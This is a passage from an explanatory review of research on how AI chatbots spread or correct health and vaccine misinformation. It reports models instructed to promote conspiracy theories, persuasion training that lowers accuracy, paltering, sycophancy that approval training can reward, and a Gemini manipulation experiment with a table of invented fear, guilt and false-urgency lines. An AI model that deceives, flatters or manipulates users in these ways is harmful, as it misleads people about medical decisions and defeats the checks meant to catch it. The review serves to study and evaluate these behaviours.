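In the first experiment, people also rated the model that promoted conspiracy theories higher than the one that debunked them, both for new information (6.2 against 5.1 out of 10) and for strength of argument (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5). They found the promoting model more collaborative and no more biased, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after talking to it. The paper's abstract and discussion also report better ratings for the promoting model, so one sentence that gives the debunking model better ratings across all four experiments combined appears to be a mistake. The most likely reason for the ratings is that people had chosen theories they found partly believable, so a model that agreed with them was more pleasant to talk to.

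Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a related study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. In that study, the more conversational a chatbot was, the more inclined people were to trust it, even when its information was badly wrong.

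A company testing a health assistant might well check whether users change their minds, whether they rate the conversation highly and whether the replies contain specific evidence. The model promoting conspiracy theories would have passed all three tests. Only checking the claims showed a clear difference between the models. In the promoting model's replies, 26.5% of claims were false, compared with 11.8% in the debunking model's.

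The second figure also matters, because it means that some people gave up a false theory partly in response to false claims. This would count as a success in a study that measured only belief.

The participants were undecided, as many people are about false vaccine claims, so the results may well apply to a parent who half believes the flu myth. They are less informative about parents with firm views. The models were instructed to mislead, so the experiments show what a model can do for someone who wants to deceive people. They don't measure how often an ordinary assistant would mislead its users.

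### Why training for persuasion costs accuracy

A model may mislead people even if nobody asks it to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. The most effective was to present as many facts and as much evidence as possible, which moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to the person's moral values and deep canvassing, a method that relies on sympathetic listening, both did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model information about the person, such as their age, politics or reasons for their view, added less than half a point on average. Across the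 strategies, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and reports that AI persuades better than human experts. AI's ability to produce facts quickly is probably a large part of its advantage.

The evidence strategy, which emphasized facts, made models less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o used it, 62% of the model's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop.

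Training for persuasion also made models less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, but the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 points, even though the second model had not been instructed to prefer false claims.

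The small percentages understate how many inaccurate claims a user could encounter. The average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model, strategy and training, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, of which 30%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate.

False claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The more likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce more evidence runs out of good evidence and uses bad evidence instead.

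A persuasive chatbot can still be accurate. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from the 2024 debunking conversations as true, and the chatbot that Xu and colleagues tested on the HPV vaccine was also highly accurate. In both studies, the chatbot's conclusions were well documented, and the researchers had not trained it to be more persuasive. A developer who kept adjusting a vaccine chatbot to raise parents' intentions to vaccinate, and never checked its claims, would risk misinforming them.

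### How far an accuracy instruction helps

In the third promotion experiment, researchers told GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". The model's ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by more than half, from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its ability to debunk them stayed about the same.

The average increase of 4.6 points combines two different results. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. In many of these, it began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the other 85%, it argued for the theory as instructed and raised belief by seven or eight points, 64% of the standard model's effect. So most people became more convinced of a theory that was probably false, even though the model had been told to be truthful.

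The comparison is weaker because the team recruited people for the second and third experiments separately, rather than randomly assigning them to talk to the model with or without the accuracy instruction. The later group was also eleven years younger on average, though age did not predict how easily people changed their minds. Since debunking worked equally well in both groups, the instruction is still the most likely reason for the difference.

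GPT-5.2 went further without any such instruction. Although it had permission to invent evidence, it tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations, argued against it in 62% and refused in 16%. Belief fell by 14 points among people who were supposed to hear the case for their theory, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. This shows that a developer can build strong resistance into a capable model. But Claude, Gemini and Grok promoted the theories in 88% to 97% of conversations, and the developers of all these models have since released newer ones that may behave differently. Resistance built into a model also protects people better than an instruction, because anyone setting up a chatbot to mislead people would leave the instruction out.

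A model can mislead people without saying anything false by choosing which true statements to include, a practice researchers call paltering. When standard GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate.

An assistant could easily do this with the flu myth. It could tell the parent that the nasal spray contains live flu virus, that 17% of children in one trial had a runny nose in the week after receiving it, and that in another trial fever was more common among vaccinated adults than among those given a placebo. These statements are all true, but the assistant has left out that the virus is too weak to cause illness, that 16% of the placebo group also had a runny nose, and that the vaccine caused only about one extra fever for every 90 adults. A fact-checker who rated each sentence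 separately would find no errors, yet the parent would be more convinced that the vaccine gives people flu.

An assistant can also palter in favour of the vaccine. It could report that tiredness was almost as common after a placebo as after the injection, and not mention sore arms or fever. The parent would end up with a true belief about flu and a false one about side effects. An instruction to say only accurate things would allow both replies. A better instruction would also require the facts most likely to change the parent's conclusion, such as the placebo figures, but Costello and colleagues did not test one like that.

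## How deployed assistants respond to users' vaccine myths

Unlike the models that promoted conspiracy theories, an ordinary assistant is not instructed to mislead anyone. When a parent types that the flu vaccine gives people flu, the assistant usually replies that this is false. Assistants make more mistakes on practical details such as doses and age limits. Researchers know much less about what happens when the parent keeps arguing.

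### Answers to direct questions

Pennsylvania had more than 1,000 measles cases by early October 2026, the most of any US state that year. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes an informal test that a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania ran that month. Staff asked ChatGPT whether they should vaccinate a child, whether the vaccine causes autism, whether its ingredients are toxic and whether healthy food protects against measles. ChatGPT strongly recommended the vaccine, replied that the best available evidence shows no autism risk, and explained what each ingredient is for.

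The staff then asked for help in refusing the vaccine. When they asked what to tell a doctor to support their decision, ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to prepare questions about their concerns. It also found a local practice that accepts unvaccinated children, but noted that the practice might not be willing to sign an exemption. Both replies gave a reluctant parent useful help without making up medical reasons to refuse the vaccine.

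Another reply was less helpful. Asked for key papers on the vaccine's risks, ChatGPT said it would separate real adverse effects from findings that later research had contradicted, but it listed no papers. The vaccine does have real risks, including rare seizures caused by fever, which ChatGPT mentioned elsewhere in the test. A parent who asks for evidence and receives none could reasonably suspect the assistant of hiding it. Ross, however, treats the reply as ChatGPT refusing to go along with a leading request.

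ChatGPT also suggested ways to win over a sceptical relative, including a "regret test" in which the relative imagines a vaccinated child with a sore arm, then an unvaccinated child who becomes seriously ill with measles. This compares a mild outcome of one choice with a bad outcome of the other. ChatGPT did acknowledge that the larger harm is less likely, but a fairer comparison would include the likelihood of each outcome.

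Ross gives no model version, and a handful of questions can't show how often ChatGPT would answer this way. In a much larger test, *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, Chen, Wass and colleagues (2026) put 1,886 multiple-choice questions about 14 vaccines to 13 models in English, Spanish and Chinese. They tested seven models in October 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and six in July 2025, including GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The later group did better on average, but GPT-4o, from the earlier group, had the highest overall score (90.3%).

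| Type of question | Approximate number | Average accuracy | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing and recommendations | 787 | 82.5% | 138 |
| Effectiveness and benefits | 280 | 86.3% | 38 |
| Safety and side effects | 236 | 85.0% | 35 |
| Vaccine types and basic facts | 207 | 82.5% | 36 |
| Myths and corrections | 140 | 93.0% | 10 |

The last column shows how many questions of each type a model with average scores would get wrong. Dosing questions produce nearly fourteen times as many errors as questions about myths, both because there are more of them and because the models answer them less accurately.

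Chen and colleagues examined 150 wrong answers. About half were overgeneralisations, in which a model gave a broad statement and ignored a rule specific to the vaccine. Another third broke rules about the interval between doses, the right age, or contraindications (reasons a particular person should not have a vaccine). One model recommended two doses for people aged 15 or over who needed three. Another failed to recognise that a pregnant woman should not have a live vaccine. These mistakes are probably harder for parents to catch than a myth that a model repeats. Many parents have heard someone dispute the claim that vaccines cause autism, but few have reason to doubt a confident answer about the number of doses.

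Average accuracy was 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese. Much of this gap seems to come from the questions, which were not translations of one another. Chen and colleagues gave 100 matched questions to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and found no clear difference between languages.

In conversation, a model has to notice a myth, decide to challenge it and write the correction itself, whereas a multiple-choice test only requires it to recognise the right answer. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) describes a test of written answers. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek questions that tend to attract misinformation, on vaccines, cancer, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts judged 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and another 19.6% highly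 problematic. These figures combine all five topics, so the vaccine answers may have been better or worse. They are also hard to compare with multiple-choice scores, because a "problematic" answer is not necessarily false.

In an experiment on flu vaccination and climate change, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 149 university students check claims with ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 depending on their account (*Human-Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*). ChatGPT consistently explained why inaccurate claims were wrong, the practice that research on corrections most clearly supports. But these students wanted to check a claim, and a parent defending one may put more pressure on the assistant to agree.

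### When the user keeps arguing

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It may not show up in tests that ask only one question at a time. For example, an assistant could tell a parent that the flu vaccine can't cause flu, but then, on hearing that three relatives caught flu straight after the injection, reply that some people do seem to get it that way.

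University of Arizona News' *Study* describes research, published in 2026, that tested seven models in long conversations: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3-70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a conversation contained repeated false statements, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to endorse them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, so a user's impression could depend on when they stopped reading.

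All seven models were more vulnerable on obscure topics. This is mildly reassuring for the flu myth, which is widely discussed, but less so for a new rumour or a rarer vaccine. In the test by Chen and colleagues, average accuracy was 90.5% for flu and 76.4% for dengue. A model that is less accurate about dengue vaccines may also be more likely to abandon correct answers when a user argues against them.

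The researchers also made their prompts increasingly argumentative. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable, but mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers could not interpret reliably, so the ranking may be weak evidence of whether it really gave in.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected their errors every time they had a second opportunity. A model could achieve the same result just by reversing its answer whenever someone challenged it. If such a model answered 93 of 100 questions about myths correctly and users challenged every answer, it would correct all seven errors but abandon all 93 correct answers. A useful test therefore has to include both mistaken and justified objections. For example, if an assistant says the flu vaccine never causes fever and a parent points out that it sometimes does, the assistant should change its answer.

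Marvin Slepian, a cardiologist and the study's senior author, argues that these weaknesses have persisted through three years of research. The university's account doesn't describe the false statements as medical, and all seven models are old, so the study is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is in current health assistants. There is even less evidence on medical conversations. In July, Munnangi and Savage (2026) wrote in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Misconceptions in Multi-Turn Medical Conversations* that it was "largely unexamined" whether models can reliably correct patients' misconceptions over several turns.

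### How training on approval can reward agreement

Companies often train assistants partly on people's preferences. People compare two replies to the same message, and a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Further training makes the assistant more likely to write replies that the second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the assistant can learn to agree with users, even though nobody intended it.

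A small preference can have a large effect. Suppose the assistant tells 10% of parents who mention the flu myth that they have a point, and corrects the rest. When parents compare the two kinds of reply, 60% prefer the agreeable one, which gives odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. In a standard version of this training, carried through to its optimum, the odds of an agreeable reply change as follows:

new odds = old odds × 1.5^(1/β)

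β measures how strongly the training holds the assistant to its earlier behaviour. The share of agreeable replies rises from 10% to about 14% if β is 1, and to about 86% if β is 0.1, even though 40% of parents preferred the correction.

The numbers are invented, but users' ratings in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues showed that people do sometimes prefer a misleading model. Those ratings were not used for training. In April 2025, however, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem.

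The result depends on who rates the replies and what they reward. If raters check the facts and 60% prefer the correction, the same formula makes the model agree with the user less often. Developers' written rules for their models can also discourage sycophancy. People who already believe the flu myth are probably the worst judges of a reply about it, and they are also the people most likely to rate one in ordinary use.

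### A chatty style makes false advice more believable

An assistant can sound agreeable without agreeing with the user's claims, but its tone also affects what people believe. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar randomly assigned 477 adults to a more or less conversational health assistant that gave false information, and found that a conversational style increased trust. According to McVerry, participants believed they were helping to test a new product, and one of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

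Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes the design in more detail. The assistant, called Aida, followed a fixed script. In the chatty version, it greeted people, made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter. This made Aida seem less cold and mechanical, which was associated with higher trust, but it did not make people think Aida was more accurate or objective. Because the chatty version combined these features, the experiment can't show whether the small talk mattered more than, for example, the typing effect.

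Liao and Sundar also tested ways of prompting people to check the information. Some participants saw only a cue that they could not use, some had to click a button to verify the claim, some could choose whether to click, and the rest had no such option. The cue alone made little difference, but people who checked found the information less credible. Of the 122 people who had a choice, 61 checked. These 61 may have been more sceptical from the start, so the people who had to check provide better evidence that checking helps. Because every claim that people could check was false, the experiment doesn't show whether the button would also reassure them about a true one.

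In a May 2026 experiment, Yazan (2026) similarly found that a warm style increased people's agreement with a chatbot when it was wrong, even though they could search the web or consult another AI source. Whether people checked an answer depended mostly on how much they already trusted chatbots, not on the answer itself. Consulting more AI sources was associated with higher accuracy, but searching the web was not.

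In the HPV vaccine trials, a more conversational style did not clearly raise intentions to vaccinate. Those chatbots gave mostly accurate information, so adding small talk to a vaccine assistant may help little when the assistant is right and may make its occasional dosing errors more convincing. Acknowledging a parent's worry is different from small talk because it responds to something the parent said.

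### Why people who ask AI about health believe more myths

KFF surveyed 2,480 US adults in May 2026. Among those who used AI for health advice at least weekly, 35% thought it "probably" or "definitely" true that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of those who never did. The same comparison for social media showed a wider gap, 37% against 16%. Both links remained after KFF adjusted for age, race and ethnicity, education and political party.

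The poll measured belief and AI use at the same time, so the belief may have come first. A parent who has heard the autism claim from a cousin has more reason than other parents to ask a chatbot about it. Some parents may also turn to chatbots because their doctor grew impatient with their doubts.

Having no doctor to ask could also lead people both to use AI and to believe myths, since they may rely on a chatbot and miss the explanation a doctor would have given them. KFF's *Poll* (2026) reports that 39% of people without a health provider they trust leaned towards believing the autism myth, compared with 24% of those with one. In an earlier KFF poll (2026), one in five people who used AI for health said trouble affording or reaching care was a major reason.

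In the poll, 35% of weekly AI users believed the myth, compared with 20% of people who never use AI. For social media use alone to explain this gap, about 90% of weekly AI users would have to use social media for health weekly, compared with 19% of people who never use AI, which seems unlikely. This estimate assumes that everyone either uses social media for health weekly, with a 37% chance of believing the myth, or never does, with a 16% chance. Trust in a provider explains even less by itself. It would account for the whole 15-point gap only if every weekly AI user lacked a trusted provider and every non-user had one.

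None of these factors is probably the full explanation by itself, but several together might be, especially if people who already doubt vaccines are more likely to ask a chatbot about them. Chatbots may also contribute, such as by giving in to a user who argues. Even if chatbots reduce belief in myths, their users could remain more misinformed than other people, just as hospital patients are sicker than other people even when treatment works. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use an assistant, or at least track the same people's beliefs and chatbot use over time.

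Records of real conversations would help too, but usually only the company and the user can see them. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, describe a man who developed bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what ChatGPT had told him. DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a right to their own health conversations and independent researchers to have continuing access to the systems. Without such access, outsiders can measure how assistants answer test questions but cannot measure how those answers affect the public's beliefs.

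### When the CDC's page conflicts with the research

All of these tests need a standard for correct answers, and official guidance usually provides it. Chen and colleagues checked answers against health authorities' guidance and published research. They also recommend connecting vaccine chatbots to the immunisation guidelines of the user's own country, as the team behind the Chinese HPV trial did. This would probably reduce dosing errors, but only if the official pages are reliable.

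The CDC's website used to state that studies show "no link" between vaccines and autism, according to *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025), a report from National Memo, a partisan outlet. The CDC changed the page in November 2025, under the health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) attacked the new version for suggesting that vaccines may cause autism. Pezzulo (2026), in *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety*, quotes the page as it stood in July 2026. The page called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research has not excluded a link with vaccines given in infancy.

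A study can limit how large an effect could be, but it can't rule out every tiny effect. Suppose a study found no difference in autism rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated children, with a confidence interval from one fewer to one more autistic child per 1,000. A tiny effect would still be possible, but a large one would be very unlikely. Requiring proof of exactly zero effect sets an impossible standard, which Schmid and Betsch listed among the techniques of science denial. No new evidence had appeared to justify the change either. In *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in August that Kennedy's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link, even as the administration carried out an order from President Trump on childhood vaccines.

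An assistant that searches the web and trusts government websites could easily repeat the CDC's new statement as settled science. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) warns that answers based on web searches depend on the quality of the pages, how users phrase their questions and what they already believe. A parent who asks for "the CDC's warning about vaccines and autism" is likely to get that statement. DeVerna and colleagues add that searching many sources doesn't ensure that an assistant will prioritize reliable medical evidence.

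There is little evidence on how assistants have handled the conflict. In the Pennsylvania test, eleven months after the change, ChatGPT cited the CDC for the two-dose measles schedule but answered the autism question in line with the research. Ross's account of that answer doesn't mention the CDC's new wording, so ChatGPT may have retrieved the page and not followed it, or may never have retrieved it. In September 2026, the physician Céline Gounder put 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects to the US government's own chatbot. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* reports both right and wrong answers.

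An assistant should cite a health agency for the agency's policy and research for what vaccines do. If a parent says that the CDC now questions whether vaccines are free of autism risk, the assistant should confirm this, since a denial would be false and the parent could quickly check it. The assistant can say that the CDC's page changed in November 2025, explain that the new wording requires a kind of proof that no study could provide, and link to the main studies and to medical bodies outside the US government. It should also say that the CDC's page conflicts with the research, so that the parent knows why the assistant is not simply following the CDC.

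*Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many paediatricians no longer feel able to recommend the CDC's information to parents, and that some have written their own guidance. Still, an assistant has no good reason to reject everything the CDC publishes. The agency's explanation of why the flu vaccine can't cause flu is based on what the vaccine contains, which anyone can check elsewhere. A company that lets its assistant overrule a health agency also takes on considerable power over what people believe, so the assistant should give reasons and sources that a doubtful parent can examine.

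Official schedules are partly rules, so an agency can change which vaccines it recommends and when, although it can't change the fact that vaccines don't cause autism. The schedule itself may also be unsettled. KFF reports that in 2026 a federal judge suspended the appointments of 13 members of the committee that recommends vaccines to Americans and put recent changes to the childhood schedule on hold. A model relying on its training could give parents an outdated or suspended schedule. When a parent asks which vaccines a child is due, the assistant should look up the current schedule, say who issued it and when, mention any conflict with paediatricians' recommendations, and suggest confirming the dates with the child's clinic.

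## An experiment on AI manipulation in choices about health supplements

Deployed assistants seem to mislead people about vaccines mostly by accident, but someone could instruct a model to manipulate its users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment on such manipulation, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The company's Gemini 3 Pro model tried to influence about two-thirds of them on public policy, investments or health supplements. None of the tasks concerned vaccines, but the health task tested whether manipulative tactics can sway a health choice.

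### Harm from the method and harm from the result

Following a 2024 paper by El-Sayed and others, Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two harms that manipulation can cause. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to reason and decide for themselves, whatever happens afterwards. Outcome harm is the person ending up worse off, which happens only if the manipulation works and the new belief or choice is against their interests.

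Suppose an assistant tells a parent that their daughter will probably end up in intensive care if she catches flu. If the parent has her vaccinated out of terror, the daughter is better protected, but the parent has still suffered process harm. The EU's AI Act, which bans manipulation only where significant harm is likely, would probably not cover this case. Honest advice can also lead to bad outcomes, such as a child's rare reaction to a vaccine.

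The experiment used indirect measures of both kinds of harm. The researchers counted how often the model used manipulative tactics as a proxy for process harm, and measured whether people changed their preferences or behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. Because people can also change their minds for good reasons, Akbulut and colleagues call the second measure persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy.

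### The choice between two invented supplements

The 3,189 people in the health task believed they were testing a new AI health platform. They chose a topic (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and read about two made-up supplements. For every topic, one supplement worked better but carried more risk. For example, one sleep tablet put 90% of users to sleep within 20 minutes but left 30% groggy the next morning, while the other took at least an hour and had few side effects. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (entirely for one) to 100 (entirely for the other).

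The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- **Told to manipulate.** Gemini had a hidden goal of promoting one supplement and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- **Hidden goal only.** Gemini had the same kind of goal but no instruction to use the tactics. Its instructions also ruled out deceiving people or inventing misinformation.
- **Cards.** Participants did not talk to an AI. They turned over cards with invented customer reviews, three praising one supplement and three criticising the other.

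The chats lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then marked their preference again. They could give up between 20% and 100% of a bonus payment for a trial supply lasting three to seven days, and could ask to consult a health adviser. At the end, the researchers revealed the deception and gave everyone a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood.

The study covers eight tactics, which the team chose with help from outside experts. The examples in the table are invented, and all promote the flu vaccine, because people can use these tactics for a good cause too.

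| Tactic | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel they are acting badly | "A parent who really loved her wouldn't hesitate." |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating a danger or making one up | "If she catches flu, she'll probably end up in intensive care." |
| Othering and maligning | Casting another group as bad or to blame | "Only selfish cranks question this vaccine." |
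| Doubt in one's environment | Undermining trust in the people and institutions around someone | "You can't believe anything your friends tell you about health." |
| Doubt in one's perception | Undermining trust in someone's own memory or judgement | "You're probably imagining that your cousin was ill." |
| False promises | Offering a benefit that is very unlikely to follow | "She won't be ill once this winter." |
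| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to do what others do | "Do you want to be the only parent in her class who refused?" |
| False urgency or scarcity | Inventing a deadline or shortage | "The clinic runs out tonight." |

### What changed people's preferences

Akbulut and colleagues counted a preference as reversed if someone initially favoured the other supplement and then crossed the midpoint of the scale. They counted it as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already agreed moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

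| Health task | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reversed | 55% (271 of 492) | 41% (197 of 484) | 46% (234 of 505) |
| Preference strengthened | 59% (333 of 567) | 50% (300 of 600) | 58% (315 of 546) |
| Gave up bonus money for a trial | 11.0% | 9.9% | 9.7% |
| Asked to consult an adviser | 21.4% | 21.1% | 20.4% |

Instructing the AI to manipulate people multiplied the odds of a reversed preference by 1.42 compared with the cards (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.82), or about nine extra reversals for every 100 people who had favoured the other supplement. The difference between the two AI conditions was larger, at 14 in every 100, and the statistical evidence for it was much stronger.

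When Gemini had only a hidden goal, it did worse than the cards at strengthening preferences (odds ratio 0.73, interval 0.58 to 0.93). It may also have reversed fewer of them (0.79, 0.62 to 1.02). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics may have kept it close to the information in its instructions, making the conversation dull. Participants found the conversation repetitive. Gemini also had little information to draw on, since no research existed on the invented products and its instructions forbade it to make any up.

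That ban makes the comparison between the AI conditions harder to interpret, because the instructions differed both in whether they asked for manipulative tactics and in whether they ruled out deception. The extra reversals could have come from emotional pressure, invented benefits or both.

Users' ratings did not reveal the manipulation. In the health task, people rated the manipulating model more knowledgeable than the one with only a hidden goal (3.3 against 2.8 out of 5), more helpful (3.2 against 2.7), and slightly more balanced. Users had also given higher ratings to the model that promoted conspiracy theories.

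Neither AI condition clearly changed whether people gave up bonus money. The odds ratio was 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) when Gemini was told to manipulate and 1.02 (0.77 to 1.36) when it had only a hidden goal. A small effect remains possible, since the first interval is consistent with an increase of up to about four percentage points.

The behaviour measures were also poorly suited to detecting manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues define the payment measure as paying for whichever supplement the participant chose, so it may include people who chose the one Gemini had argued against. Asking to see an adviser could be a sign of caution, and an assistant talking to a doubtful parent should usually welcome that request.

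### Was the model really weakest on health?

In the finance task, participants divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the policy task, they gave their views on a national issue such as police use of facial recognition. When the AI was instructed to manipulate, the odds of a reversal were 3.44 times as high as with the cards in finance, 2.10 times as high in policy and 1.42 times as high in health. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the research, says that the AI was least effective on health.

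The underlying percentages suggest a less comforting interpretation.

| Preferences or opinions reversed | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

When told to manipulate, Gemini reversed a larger share of preferences about supplements than of opinions about policy. It looks weaker on health mainly because the health cards were so persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the reviews from supposed customers on those cards may have appealed to people more than the analysts' views and search results on the others.

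The percentages are not strictly comparable, because people had known about the supplements for only a few minutes, whereas some had probably held their political opinions for years. Unlike the policy task, the health task also counted a move to exactly 50 as a reversal. Still, the results give little reason to think that people are hard to manipulate about health.

### More tactics, but not more success

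The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations. Gemini used at least one of the eight tactics in 30.3% of its replies when it was told to use them and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Even at the lower rate, 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one tactic if each reply's chance were independent. The true share is probably lower, because tactics are likely to cluster in the same conversations.

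In a separate test with simulated users, the rate was 64.5% when the model was instructed to manipulate, 22.3% when it had only a hidden goal, and 1.9% when its only task was to help the user reach a decision. This suggests that an ordinary assistant would use these tactics much less than one with something to promote.

All of these figures depend on another AI model's judgments of the replies. That model agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but matched human raters on only 57% of a harder set. When experts reviewed a small sample of the harder cases, their agreement with the AI judge was 0.15 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The difference between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably real, but the exact rates are uncertain.

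Gemini used tactics more than three times as often in one policy condition as in the other, but it reversed about the same share of opinions in both (49% and 46%). The gap in reversals was similarly small in finance. People changed their views less often in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more often in those that maligned a group or cast doubt on the person's environment. As with empathy in the HPV vaccine chats, this pattern doesn't show that fear and guilt put people off, because a model may use them when someone is already resisting.

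Other experiments also found that the frequency of manipulation was a poor predictor of its success. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an earlier test with 610 people in Britain. Gemini 3 Pro used more manipulative tactics than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly better at changing beliefs or behaviour.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, either helpful or harmful (such as making the person dependent on it). The researchers then scored every conversation with existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Of nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with how far people's beliefs moved, and only weakly (0.14). The researchers measured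 beliefs only immediately after the conversation, so they could have missed tactics with delayed effects.

A developer who only counts manipulative tactics could therefore approve a model that steers people very effectively without using them. Measuring only whether users changed their minds would miss those who were frightened or shamed but not persuaded. Google DeepMind relies mainly on measuring changed minds when it decides whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the largest odds ratio for belief change was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the company's alert threshold, which the card does not give.

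Models from different companies also differ in how readily they try to persuade people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, an analysis published by the research organisation FAR.AI, sums up its finding in its title as "GPT and Claude Improved, Gemini Worsened". The rates for Gemini 3 Pro may therefore not apply to the assistant a parent uses.

### What a vaccine version would need

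Choosing between a fast tablet that causes grogginess and a slow one that doesn't is a matter of taste. People who switched had not necessarily come to believe anything false, and since the products did not exist, they had no earlier opinions of them to defend. A version of the experiment about vaccines should recruit people who believe a particular myth, such as the idea that the flu vaccine gives people flu, and measure that belief with several questions. It should also ask about side effects, in case people replace the myth with a false belief that the vaccine has none.

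Another problem is that the cards were invented, one-sided testimonials, so comparing Gemini with them shows how it performs against something close to advertising. To find out whether manipulation achieves anything that honesty doesn't, researchers would need to compare it with a complete and accurate answer. They could give two groups chatbots that explain the same facts about the flu vaccine, with one chatbot also using guilt and social pressure. A third group could read the facts in a leaflet. Unlike the supplement experiment, this would isolate the effect of the tactics, and no group would hear arguments for the myth.

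An experiment on vaccination would still mean manipulating people about a real medical decision. Parents who learned afterwards that a chatbot had shamed them into vaccinating might trust vaccines less than before, and a debriefing might not restore that trust. King says that Google DeepMind is exploring how to test manipulation ethically where people hold deep personal beliefs. An ethics committee might reasonably allow only the milder tactics.

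Giving up part of a small bonus for a few days' supply of tablets is also a much smaller decision than vaccinating a child. A vaccine trial should check medical records, which would require far more people. It would need nearly 3,800 parents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in vaccination from 30% to 33%. Researchers would also have to repeat the trial in different countries. In the supplement task, people in India were more likely than those in Britain or the United States to give up money or ask for an adviser, even though fewer of them strengthened their preferences.

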